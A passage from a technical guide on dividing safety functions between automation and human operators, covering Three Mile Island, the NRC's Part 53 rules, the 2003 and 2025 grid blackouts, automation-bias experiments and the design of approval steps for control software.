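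The two approaches can give different results. Suppose a crew has 25 minutes to open a valve and the analyst calculates that they need 15. The calculation would let the designer leave the valve to the crew, whereas the 30-minute convention would call for automation or a special justification. The convention seems the better default for a new plant, because estimates of diagnosis time are weak and it gives the crew extra time if they are confused in a way the analyst did not foresee. The calculation is more useful for an existing plant, where automating a valve may be expensive.

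### Three Mile Island and the right to override

Neither approach covers an operator who intervenes early and makes things worse. This happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Within about eight seconds, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving a signal to open.

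About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency cooling pumps. Within another three minutes, the operators had stopped one pump and cut back the flow from the other. They were watching the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure, and had been trained never to let it fill completely. The level was rising because steam was forming elsewhere and pushing water into the tank, while the system as a whole was losing water. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve to stop the leak, and about half the core melted.

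The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It attributed their error to more than carelessness. A relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling. An engineer at the reactors' manufacturer had urged the company to send out clearer instructions, but they never reached Three Mile Island.

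Operators need a way to stop an automatic safety action, because emergency pumps can start on a false signal. If nobody could stop the pumps, they would fill the system and force water through relief valves, which might then stick open. The useful question is what operators must establish before they intervene.

Under emergency procedures written after the Three Mile Island accident, operators may cut back the cooling only if several readings agree, including readings that show the coolant is well below its boiling point at the current pressure and the steam generators can remove heat. During the accident, the pressuriser level looked high enough, but the coolant was at or close to boiling, so these procedures would have kept the pumps running. IEEE 603, the design standard for US nuclear safety systems, also requires that a protective action run to completion once it has started, and that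 an operator take a deliberate step to return the system to normal.

The same arrangement would suit an automatic valve in a chemical plant or waterworks. The operator could reopen it, but only after checking specified readings, at least one of which does not depend on the instrument that might be misleading.

### The US rule of March 2026

In March 2026 the NRC published 10 CFR Part 53, a set of licensing rules that developers of commercial nuclear plants may use instead of the older ones. The rules took effect on 29 April, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). The full text is in eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), part of the government's online edition of federal regulations.

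Under § 53.730(d), an applicant must analyse what the plant has to do to stay safe and describe how the design assigns each safety function to human action, automation, active safety features, passive safety features, inherent characteristics or a combination of these. For heat removal, the five options might be an operator who opens a valve, a controller that opens it, a motor-driven pump, a tank that drains by gravity, and a core small enough to lose its heat through the vessel wall.

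This provision sets no 30-minute limit and does not name functions that must be automatic. Like the NRC's AI levels, it does not distinguish consent from exception, so a reviewer should also ask for each function's level of automation.

Other parts of the rule respond to the problems at Three Mile Island. Control rooms must directly show whether relief and safety valves that matter to a safety function are open or closed. In an emergency, a plant may depart from its licence conditions if this is immediately necessary to protect the public and no adequate action within the conditions is apparent. A senior operator, or the equivalent at a plant with the simpler licensing described below, must approve the departure before anyone acts.

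#### Plants that do not rely on people for safety

§ 53.800 creates a class of "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, whose safety does not depend on human action. A design must meet five criteria:

1. It meets the rule's safety limits without credit for any human action to mitigate an event.
2. The risk assessment shows that it also meets the criteria for each analysed event without human action.
3. The function allocation shows that no function required for safety relies on a credited human action.
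4. The plant's response relies only on features that credible human errors cannot disable, and that would not credibly need manual operation if equipment failed.
5. The assessments find no important human action that the plant needs for adequate defence in depth, which means having several independent layers of protection.

Criterion 4 is the most demanding because it covers mistaken actions as well as omitted ones. A plant could meet the first three criteria with emergency pumps that start reliably by themselves. It would still fail the fourth if an operator could credibly turn the pumps off by mistake, as operators did at Three Mile Island.

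Criterion 5 is less strict than in the draft. One commenter objected that the draft seemed to require every protective layer to work without people, which would be excessive and probably impractical. The NRC (2026) agreed in its replies to comments that adequate defence in depth did not require this, and it changed the wording. Operators can still provide an extra layer, as long as the plant does not need it.

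Another commenter wanted criterion 4 to list "digital software/controls" among the acceptable ways to protect against human error. The NRC refused because it wanted highly robust mechanisms, such as inherent features or purpose-built engineering protections. Software can still run such a plant, but a developer probably cannot qualify for the simpler licensing just by showing that an automatic controller has replaced the operator.

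A third commenter complained that the staffing rules focused too much on operators and did not account for how automated future reactors would be. The NRC replied that the key question is whether safe operation relies on the operator, however autonomous the plant is. This is a better test than counting automated functions, because a plant could automate almost everything and still need a person for one rare, vital action. A small reactor with little software might also be able to run safely without an operator.

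Self-reliant plants still have operators. They hold a general licence without applying individually, but they must complete NRC-approved training and examinations and keep up their proficiency. The plant must have enough of them to monitor its fuelled reactors continually. Under § 53.730(b)(8), licensed operators at every plant must be able to start a shutdown immediately from their location. Morgan Lewis notes that operators of self-reliant plants may work remotely, so the communications link would have to carry the shutdown command. Letting operators shut down the reactor has little downside, because a mistaken shutdown leaves the plant in its safe state. It also provides a backup, because automatic equipment can fail in ways that a manual switch does not, as Salem showed.

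#### Refusing a demand from the grid

Part 53 also allows load following, in which a reactor automatically changes its output in response to outside signals about electricity demand. Something has to be able to refuse a demand that could challenge safe operation, or that the condition of the equipment rules out. Under § 53.740(f), at least one of three things must be immediately capable of refusing:

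- an automatic protection system with more cautious limits than those the plant otherwise relies on
- an automated control system
- a licensed operator.

The rule therefore permits fully autonomous refusal. During load following, it also waives the usual requirement that a licensed operator monitor the plant whenever someone operates equipment that could indirectly affect reactor power.

Automation is well suited to refusing grid demands, because a wrong refusal only leaves the reactor at its present output while the grid finds power elsewhere. How much protection this gives depends on who or what decides. A control system that both follows demands and decides whether to refuse them lacks the independence of a separate protection system. An operator can recognise an odd demand that no preset limit covers, but may not do so quickly enough when signals arrive all day.

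### Three speeds of disconnection on a grid

A power grid has no equivalent of the rods. It protects itself by disconnecting things, at three quite different speeds.

Protective relays are the fastest of these systems, and no person could approve their actions in time. They measure the current and voltage on a line, transformer or generator, and open a breaker when the readings indicate a fault, such as a short circuit. The main relay and breaker typically clear a fault on a high-voltage line within a tenth of a second. Backup relays wait up to a second or two so that the equipment closest to the fault can act first.

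Automatic load shedding deals with a shortage of generation. When generators supply less power than customers use, the spinning machines on the grid give up some of their stored energy and slow down, and the frequency falls. The initial rate is roughly

f × d / (2 × H)

where f is the normal frequency, d is the missing share of power and H is the number of seconds for which the machines' stored energy could supply full output. For a 50 Hz grid with H of 4 seconds and a sudden 10% shortage, the rate is 50 × 0.1 / 8, or about 0.6 Hz per second. Continental Europe begins to shed load at 49 Hz, which this grid would reach in under two seconds if nothing else responded. Relays then disconnect blocks of customers in steps, each within a fraction of a second, until supply and demand balance.

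Operators can also order load shedding by opening breakers remotely or telephoning the companies that run local networks. This takes minutes, sometimes half an hour, so it suits problems that develop slowly, such as a shortage on a cold night or a line that is overheating but has not yet failed. In Texas in February 2021, the frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes, and more generators were due to disconnect after nine. It fell to within a hundredth of a hertz of 59.3 Hz, where automatic load shedding begins, before cuts ordered by operators brought it back up.

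| Action | Trigger | Time scale | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Current and voltage that indicate a fault | About 0.1 second, or up to 1–2 seconds for backup | Fully autonomous |
| Automatic load shedding | Low frequency | A fraction of a second per step | Fully autonomous |
| Ordered load shedding | An operator's judgement of a shortage or overload | Minutes to half an hour | Manual or advisory |

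### Ohio, August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy. The alarm software had stopped working shortly after 14:00, and the company's operators did not know. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines sagged into trees and relays disconnected them. Each relay worked correctly, but the power moved to other lines and overloaded them, while the voltage around Cleveland and Akron fell.

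The joint US-Canada task force's 2004 final report found that the failure spread beyond Ohio when one more line, Sammis–Star, was lost just before 16:06. It concluded that shedding 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before then, manually or automatically, could have averted the blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to shed load at low voltage, and its operators did not try to shed any by hand. The task force thought it may already have been too late for people to prevent the blackout by about 15:46, when the companies involved began to realise how serious the situation was.

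The area had low-frequency load shedding, but it could not help at this stage because Ohio was still connected to the rest of the eastern grid, which held the frequency near normal while the local voltage sank. The relays began to disconnect customers in Cleveland only after the city had separated from the wider grid, around 16:10. They shed roughly 1,300 MW, nearly the amount that might have prevented the blackout if it had been shed earlier. The relays were fully autonomous and worked as designed, but they measured frequency, and detecting this failure in time required measuring voltage.

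A backup relay also caused the loss of Sammis–Star itself. The line had no short circuit, but its high current and low voltage met the relay's criteria for one. The trip was in effect a spurious action, and it shifted the line's load onto others that could not carry it. The cascade was over within about seven minutes.

The task force recommended more effective and wider use of automatic protection, including load shedding. It also recommended shielding operators from liability or retaliation if they shed load under approved guidelines. An operator who blacks out part of a city to prevent something worse can rarely prove afterwards that it was necessary. Operators may therefore wait too long, which is a reason to automate even when they have enough time to act.

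### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 involved voltage that was too high. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the first blackout of its kind and Europe's most severe in over 20 years.

Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain the electric and magnetic fields in equipment without delivering useful energy. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, and a surplus raises the voltage. Generators and shunt reactors (large coils unrelated to nuclear reactors) can absorb the surplus. A shunt reactor can only be connected or disconnected, but a suitably controlled generator can continuously adjust how much it absorbs.

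In the half hour before the blackout, power on the European grid swung back and forth in two episodes. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that this worked but also raised the voltage in Spain. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage was at times low during the swings.

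The voltage began to climb at 12:32:00. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW was lost at 12:33:16, and 928 MW over the next two seconds. Each loss removed generators that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators tripped. By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and five seconds later they had lost their last link to France.

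#### Voltage control

The panel found several weaknesses in how Spain controlled voltage. Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, so when their output fell they absorbed less just as the grid needed them to absorb more. Some conventional generators did not provide the voltage support expected under the rules, which neither specified how quickly they should respond nor imposed an economic penalty. Spain also let its 400 kV network run at up to 435 kV, close to the voltage at which generators could disconnect.

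Shunt reactors could not make up for this. About 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E, and operators could not switch on the rest manually in time. They had 57 seconds between the start of the rise and the first large trip, far less than the five minutes that chemical plants allow for deciding how to respond to even an unambiguous alarm.

It is less certain that automatic switching would have prevented the blackout. Power Magazine reports that, in the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade, which suggests that the unused capacity mattered. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argued that the shunt reactors worked correctly but that static equipment cannot replace the dynamic control generators should have provided. The company had an interest in blaming generators, but its technical point is sound. The two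 explanations are compatible because Spain lacked both fast switching and enough continuous control.

Accounts of the resulting recommendation also differ. Power Magazine describes it as a call for grid operators to automate their shunt reactors. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a softer recommendation that operators analyse approaches to such situations in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate.

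Switching a shunt reactor is a strong candidate for full autonomy by the criteria used for the water works. The time available can be under a minute, the action is easy to reverse, and connecting a shunt reactor needlessly usually just lowers the voltage somewhat. But the controller would need limits for oscillations, because a simple rule that connected shunt reactors at high voltage and disconnected them at low voltage might have switched them back and forth during the swings that morning.

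An earlier warning might also have given operators more time. The voltage had been unusually variable since the morning, and pv magazine reports that control rooms had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied. A display of that gap would have been purely advisory, but it could have prompted operators to connect more shunt reactors or call on more generators before 12:32. EPRI, a US electricity research institute, found that Spain had already faced persistent overvoltage and repeated disconnections but had not widely adopted automatic switching.

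#### Load shedding in the wrong conditions

Automatic load shedding started in both countries and worked as designed, but it could not stop the collapse because it was designed for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers can make high voltage worse, since it leaves the lines more lightly loaded. Power Magazine adds that present schemes often disconnect rooftop solar panels along with the customers, removing generation the grid needs. The panel recommended updating defence plans to detect and respond to fast voltage changes.

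Shedding load would have helped in Ohio in 2003, where voltage was low, but it was the wrong remedy for high voltage in Spain. An engineer who gives a machine authority to disconnect customers therefore has to specify the conditions in which disconnection helps and test the trigger against more than one kind of failure.

### What a wrong disconnection costs

A spurious reactor trip mostly costs money. A 1,000 MW plant that stays shut for a day loses $1.2 million in sales if electricity sells for $50 per megawatt-hour. The trip also puts some stress on the equipment and relies on the cooling systems, so operators do not want many of them, but it normally harms nobody outside the plant. Designers can therefore let the protection system trip the reactor before a fault is confirmed, and can make a loss of power cause a trip.

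Grid engineers cannot copy that arrangement. If every load-shedding relay disconnected its customers whenever it lost power or its signal, minor equipment faults would keep blacking out neighbourhoods. Grid relays generally need a positive signal and a working battery before they open a breaker. This makes them less likely to disconnect customers needlessly but more likely to fail to act when they should.

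Even a correct disconnection does harm. In Britain in August 2019, a frequency event disconnected over a million customers for nearly an hour, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*. Automatic load shedding kept the rest of the grid running, but the people it cut off had no say in it. To limit the harm, grids shed load in small steps and stop as soon as the frequency recovers, and planners try to exempt hospitals and other essential users. Letting the grid collapse is much worse, because a collapsed grid is not a safe state. After the Iberian blackout, some parts of Spain waited 16 hours for power, and several attempts to restart local networks failed.

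Both industries leave recovery mainly to people. Under Part 53, if a plant has shut down after an earthquake stronger than its operating limit, the licensee must show the NRC that the features the plant needs for safety are undamaged or repaired before restarting it. Grid operators rebuild a network section by section, matching generation to load at each step. People usually have time to check, as with the restart at the water works.

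Nuclear plants and power grids also depend on each other. During the 2003 blackout, nine US reactors tripped, which made them safe but removed their output from a grid that was already failing. Most of them also lost the outside electricity that normally runs their cooling pumps and had to use diesel generators. The Iberian generators that disconnected to avoid damage from high voltage raised the voltage further for those still connected. Anyone setting a plant's disconnection limit should therefore find out how many others will disconnect at the same reading.

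## Running the advisory and consent-required stages

The hypothetical water works kept a person involved in two decisions, correcting the dosing and restarting after contamination. A plant can introduce software for such decisions in stages. The software first runs without showing operators its output, then displays its advice, and finally, where requiring consent suits the function, prepares actions for operators to approve. The plant needs to test how well operators check the software as much as it tests the software itself, because in experiments many people accept a machine's wrong answer even after looking at readings that contradict it.

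### Silent running

During silent running, the software reads live plant data and works out what it would recommend, but operators never see the results. It has no connection to any pump or valve. Operators work as before, so their decisions are independent of the software and show how well the plant runs without it. Engineers can't easily recover that baseline once operators have got used to the advice.

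For each recommendation, the log should record the time, the readings the software used, its confidence and version number, what the operators did and how the plant responded. It should also record when operators acted and the software recommended nothing. Suppose that in three months the operators changed the chlorine dose 50 times and the software recommended 45 of those changes. It matched 90% of the operators' changes, but that figure leaves out any recommendations they didn't follow. If the software recommended 60 changes in total, there were 15 of these, and some might have put the wrong dose into the town's water.

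A process engineer who was not on shift can review the cases where the operator and the software disagreed. It helps to show the engineer the readings first, then both answers without saying which came from the software. Some of the agreements need checking too. If the operator and the software both rely on an analyser that has drifted, they will arrive at the same wrong dose, and only a laboratory sample will reveal the error.

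Nobody can observe what the software's dose would have done, because the plant received the operator's dose. Dangerous faults may also never occur during the trial. Engineers can partly fill both gaps by replaying old incidents and running the software on a simulator.

### Displayed advice

Once operators see the advice, the log has to cover their checking as well. It should record when the advice appeared, which readings the operator opened and for how long, what the operator did, and the reason for any rejection.

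The order in which the screen presents information matters. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, a web experiment with 290 participants, Benk and Miller (2026) compared a design that recommends an answer with a "hypothesis-driven" one, which helps people weigh the evidence for and against possible answers. Participants performed equally well with both, but those who saw recommendations required less evidence before deciding. Managers who measured only correct decisions would miss this difference. For the restart after contamination, where there are hours to spare, operators could see the test results and record their own judgement before the screen shows the software's recommendation. For a dosing error, the screen could at least show the conflicting readings beside the recommendation.

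Rejecting advice should also take no more work than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. Requiring a written explanation only for rejections would probably have the same effect. The plant could ask operators to pick a reason from a short list whether they accept or reject the advice, or collect the reasons afterwards.

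Operators should know where the software is weak. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on instructions about one specific weakness in an AI aid and found that the instructions improved joint performance. A warning that a model was not trained on data from a drifting analyser is therefore likely to be more useful to an operator than a general warning that the model can be wrong.

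### Prepared actions awaiting approval

Suppose that, at the consent-required step, the chlorine analyser reads low and the software prepares a higher dose. Before deciding, the operator should see:

- the fault the software has inferred, with the readings that support it and any that don't
- at least one relevant reading that the software did not use, such as the latest laboratory sample
- every change the system will make, including changes to alarm limits and to other controllers
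- the result to expect, and when
- the time left, and what will happen if nobody answers.

The laboratory sample matters most here, because it can expose a drifting analyser.

The log should record the request exactly as the operator saw it, who answered, how long the answer took, and each step the system then carried out. It should also record the plant's condition at the time of the request and again just before execution. If an operator approves a dose at 14:05 that was calculated from readings at 13:50, the plant may have changed in between. The system should therefore recheck the conditions the action depends on before carrying it out, and request consent again if they no longer hold.

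### Following a wrong diagnosis

An error of commission occurs when automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied these errors in a simulated control task. One version of their aid needed the operator's consent before acting.

In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. Valves could leak, block or stick open, and sensors could fail. When an alarm sounded, the student had to find the cause, order the right repair and keep oxygen and pressure within limits until the repair took effect. The students also did two smaller tasks at the same time.

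One group of fourteen participants had no aid. Each of the other three groups had a different aid. The first only diagnosed faults, the second also listed the necessary actions, and the third did both and then carried out the actions if the participant approved. The researchers told these groups that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid then diagnosed the first eighteen faults correctly and the nineteenth incorrectly.

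| Aid | Level | Average time to order a repair, aid correct | Wrong about the nineteenth fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Manual | Slower than with any aid | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis | Advisory | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | Advisory | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and actions, carried out on approval | Consent-required | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 |

While the aid was right, aided participants diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with 91% for the group without an aid. But 18 of the 42 aided participants followed the aid when it was wrong, on a fault that all but one of the unaided participants diagnosed correctly.

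Manzey and colleagues found no significant difference between the three aids in errors on the wrong diagnosis, but with fourteen people in each group, they could have missed quite a large difference. Five errors in fourteen are compatible with a true error rate from about 13% to 65%. The groups differed more clearly in how they checked diagnoses. For the most complex faults, a full check meant trying a control action and watching its effect. The consent group skipped this more often than the others, which may be why they approved diagnoses faster.

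Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it, which is the most awkward result for anyone designing an approval screen. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the people who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the 11 had looked at the readings without taking them in, and ran a second experiment to test this.

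This time, 88 students all used the consent version. Half of them got a wrong diagnosis at the very start. After five or twenty correct diagnoses, the aid gave everyone a wrong one. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had answered and asked what the readings had been. Of the eleven people who had approved the wrong diagnosis, six had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and approved anyway.

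A log showing that an operator opened the right page is therefore weak evidence that they checked the proposal. It might be better to have the operator type in the critical reading, or choose which of two trends the plant is following, before the approve button works. Manzey and colleagues did not test this, so a plant that adopts it should try it on a simulator and include some wrong proposals.

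Early experience of a failure seemed to protect people. Of the 44 people who had not seen the aid fail before, 9 approved the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. Participants' trust recovered over the next twenty or so correct diagnoses, but they went on checking more thoroughly. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the estimate rests on eleven errors, and the experiment lasted only hours. Still, including wrong proposals in training takes little effort, and telling people that the aid could fail had not been enough in the first experiment.

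How much an aid recommends may also affect how much harm it does when it is wrong. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots whose aircraft were icing up. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid had recommended a response.

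### AI advice in simulated chemical plants

Recent experiments with AI advice come closer to a real control room but provide less evidence about wrong advice. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, had 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant in four groups of 23. The first group had an ordinary alarm list, the second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had its procedures on screen, and the fourth also had an AI aid. The aid detected faults early, explained the likely consequences and cut the procedure down to the steps that applied.

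Each participant faced three faults. In two of them, a tank was losing pressure and participants had to adjust or replace its nitrogen supply. Those with the AI aid reacted and recovered faster than those with on-screen procedures alone, and performed better overall. In the third fault, cooling failed near the reactor, alarms flooded the screen, and participants had to prevent overheating for eighteen minutes until a field worker could fix the problem. The AI group acknowledged more alarms during this fault, but the researchers found no other significant difference.

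Sorting the alarms by priority did seem to help with the flood. The second group made fewer errors in that scenario than the first, although its adjustments were less accurate. Each comparison between groups involved about thirty statistical tests, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The AI aid's gains on the simpler faults are too strong to be due to chance, but chance could explain the lower error rate with sorted alarms. Even so, a plant whose alarms arrive in floods should probably sort them before buying an AI adviser.

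*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without AI advice in a simulation of the same process. The 47 participants wore smartwatches and eye trackers and answered questionnaires. The researchers report that the advice reduced perceived workload and improved situational awareness. They also propose a system that would estimate from the logs when an operator is likely to fail, and could then ask for approval to automate the recovery. But the request would arrive when the operator was least able to review it, so operation by exception or an automatic move to a safe state would suit that moment better.

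Amazu and colleagues did not include wrong advice in any of their three faults. Their results show how much good advice can help, but the people running a plant also need to know what happens when the advice is bad. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State News, 2025) reports on researchers who argue for testing people and algorithms together, using good, mediocre and poor algorithm output. For the dosing software, that would mean simulator sessions in which the recommended dose is sometimes slightly wrong and sometimes badly wrong.

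### Why pilots approved conflicting actions

Engineering students might be careless in ways that professionals are not. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested consent-required automation with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while receiving instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, and the pilots could refuse or correct what the automation proposed.

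Some conflicts concerned the goal itself, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's present one (Olson and Sarter, 1999, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*). Others concerned how the automation would carry out a reasonable instruction. It might do less or more than the pilot expected, or do the task in an undesirable way.

The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the conflict was in how the automation would carry out the instruction, and they were most likely to miss this kind of conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

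Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains how this can happen. Pilots check the instruments that should confirm what they expect, so they may never look at something they did not expect to change. For instance, when a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions for the approach. This makes sense if the aircraft will land from the opposite direction, but not if it is only moving to a parallel runway. The pilot checks the new runway, finds it correct, and may miss an altitude that air traffic control still requires.

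Poor displays add to the problem. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page showing an error still missed it among similar-looking numbers. In another study, pilots using a system that automatically loaded air traffic control's instructions were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude, probably because they no longer had to handle the number themselves. A pre-filled approval screen saves work in the same way, and may also make operators less likely to notice errors.

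Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation made pilots worse at detecting conflicts. Advising operators to distrust the software is therefore a poor substitute for showing them what it will do.

### What carries over to a control room

Plant operators may do better than the people in these experiments because they have more time than pilots in a descent, often work in crews, and know their plant. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four studies that found none all used specialists on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the others used paid online workers who had no stake in the answer. The evidence of bias was much weaker in the studies that did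 find it among specialists doing realistic tasks.

But the 757 pilots were also specialists, and many of their errors came from expectations and displays. Care and experience can't supply information that the screen leaves out. Plant software can easily create the same conflict. Suppose the water works' operator approves a higher chlorine dose, and the system also switches the dosing pump from matching the water flow to running at a fixed speed. The dose is correct at first, but when demand falls at midnight, the same amount of chlorine goes into less water. An approval screen that showed only the new dose would hide the change in pump mode, which is the change most likely to cause harm.

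Other differences suggest that the experiments understate how often plant operators would err. Manzey and colleagues' participants were alert and recently trained, and they met six or seven faults in forty minutes. An operator may see one such request in a month, at the end of a night shift. A plant should not use the experiments' error rates in its risk calculation, since they vary widely even among similar experiments. Manzey and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar aid in which the share of participants who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21% to 75%. A plant can still borrow the method by mixing some wrong proposals into simulator sessions and counting how many its own operators approve.

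### When nobody answers

Consent and operation by exception differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond, but they may also affect how carefully people check. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others, with essentially the same task, in which an aid carried out its repair unless the participant vetoed it. Those participants spent more time checking than people who received only recommendations, and they coped better when the automation failed completely. One possible reason is that the veto period had a fixed length, so participants gained nothing by answering quickly, whereas an approve button lets a busy operator clear the request at once. Participants also improved with practice during the experiment, which may explain part of the difference, but the result gives some reason to doubt that consent always leads to better checking.

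At either level, the designer has to choose whether the system holds, acts or goes to the safe state when time runs out.

Requiring consent usually means **holding** until someone approves. This suits a plant that can stay as it is for longer than it takes to find someone, but a real problem may continue during the wait. "Hold" also needs an exact definition. A tank controller that holds its set point goes on moving the valve to keep the level steady, whereas one that holds the valve's position may let the tank overflow.

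In operation by exception, the system acts unless the operator vetoes its proposal before a countdown ends. As with the ammonia valve, this default covers for an absent operator, but it also lets a wrong proposal through if nobody vetoes it. Even an attentive operator has a hard choice about when to step in, because there is little evidence to justify a veto early in the countdown and little time to take over by the end.

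**Going to the safe state** avoids relying on the proposal, but it interrupts production or service. If unnecessary stops are frequent, staff may lengthen the time-out or disable it. The safe state can also depend on the fault. At the water works, stopping the dosing pump is safe if there is too much chlorine. If there is too little, stopping the pump makes the problem worse, so the works should close the outlet and supply the town from its two hours of stored water.

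A rough calculation helps to choose between holding, acting and going to the safe state when a proposal goes unanswered. Let q be the probability that the proposal is right, M the harm if the plant misses a correct action, W the harm of a wrong action, and S the harm of going to the safe state. The expected harm is q × M for holding, (1 − q) × W for acting, and S for the safe state. With invented values of 10 for M, 50 for W and 3 for S, each choice is best for some values of q.

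| Probability that the proposal is right | Hold | Act | Safe state | Least harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 3 | Act |
| 0.9 | 9 | 5 | 3 | Safe state |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 3 | Safe state |
| 0.2 | 2 | 40 | 3 | Hold |

The value of q should be the software's accuracy on requests that go unanswered, not its overall accuracy. Requests tend to go unanswered when operators are busy with several alarms, and a failed instrument or power supply that sets off several alarms may also give the software bad data. Software whose proposals are right 99% of the time on ordinary days could be right much less often when nobody answers.

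The time-out must also leave time for whatever follows. For the dosing error, detection and correction take four of the fifteen minutes allowed, so the request can stay open for at most eleven. The system might sound a reminder after four minutes and call a second person after seven.

### Thirty requests an hour

Each of these arrangements works only if somebody has time to review what the software proposes. If the software sends 30 requests an hour and a proper review takes three minutes, an operator who did nothing else could review 20 and would fall behind by 10 every hour. By the end of an eight-hour shift, 80 requests would be waiting, and the last of them would wait four hours. In practice the operator will keep up by checking each request less carefully. If other duties leave 20 minutes an hour for reviews, each request gets 40 seconds, which is too short for approval to be more than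 a formality.

Getting the total just under 60 minutes is not enough, because requests arrive unevenly. If they come at random and each takes exactly three minutes, the average wait before a review starts is

3 × u / (2 × (1 − u)) minutes

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. At 10 requests an hour, u is 0.5 and the average wait is 1.5 minutes. It rises to 4.5 minutes at 15 requests and 13.5 minutes at 18. At 18 an hour, the average dosing request would pass its eleven-minute limit before anyone opened it.

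**Batching** helps when several requests have the same cause. If the reviewer can check five related requests together in five minutes, 30 requests take 30 minutes. But if requests arrive every two minutes, the first in each batch waits eight minutes for the fifth, so batching does not suit urgent actions. The reviewer can also miss a wrong request more easily when it is grouped with four good ones.

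**Thresholds** let small changes run without approval. If 24 of the 30 requests are for small dose changes, reviewing the other six takes only 18 minutes. The system then has to limit the total change as well as each step, or a series of small increases could add up to a dangerous dose. A threshold based on the software's confidence is riskier, since a model can be wrong even when its confidence is high. Reviewing two of the 24 small changes each hour would add six minutes and might reveal a pattern of errors.

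**Changing the level** may be the more honest solution. Operation by exception does not reduce the work, because all 30 announcements still need 90 minutes of checking. In 20 minutes the operator can check six or seven, so about 23 actions go ahead unreviewed. If managers can accept that, they should treat the function as fully autonomous and set limits to match. If they can't, they need fewer requests or more reviewers. Advisory operation adds to the load, because the operator has to carry out each action as well as judge it.

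| Arrangement | Review per hour | Main new risk |
|---|---|---|
| Consent for all 30 | 90 minutes | Unread approvals or a growing queue |
| Six batches of five | 30 minutes | Delay, and errors hidden within a batch |
| Consent for six large changes, sample of two small ones | 24 minutes | Small changes that add up |
| By exception for all 30 | 90 minutes | Unchecked actions go ahead |
| Fully autonomous, sample of two | 6 minutes | Staff find errors only afterwards |

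Approval times in the log will show whether approvals have become a formality. If a review should take three minutes and half the approvals arrive within ten seconds, operators are not reviewing those proposals. An approval rate near 100% is harder to interpret, because nearly all the software's proposals may be correct. Planting wrong proposals would show whether operators are checking, as long as the system blocks those proposals from running even if approved.

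### A mining prototype with three settings

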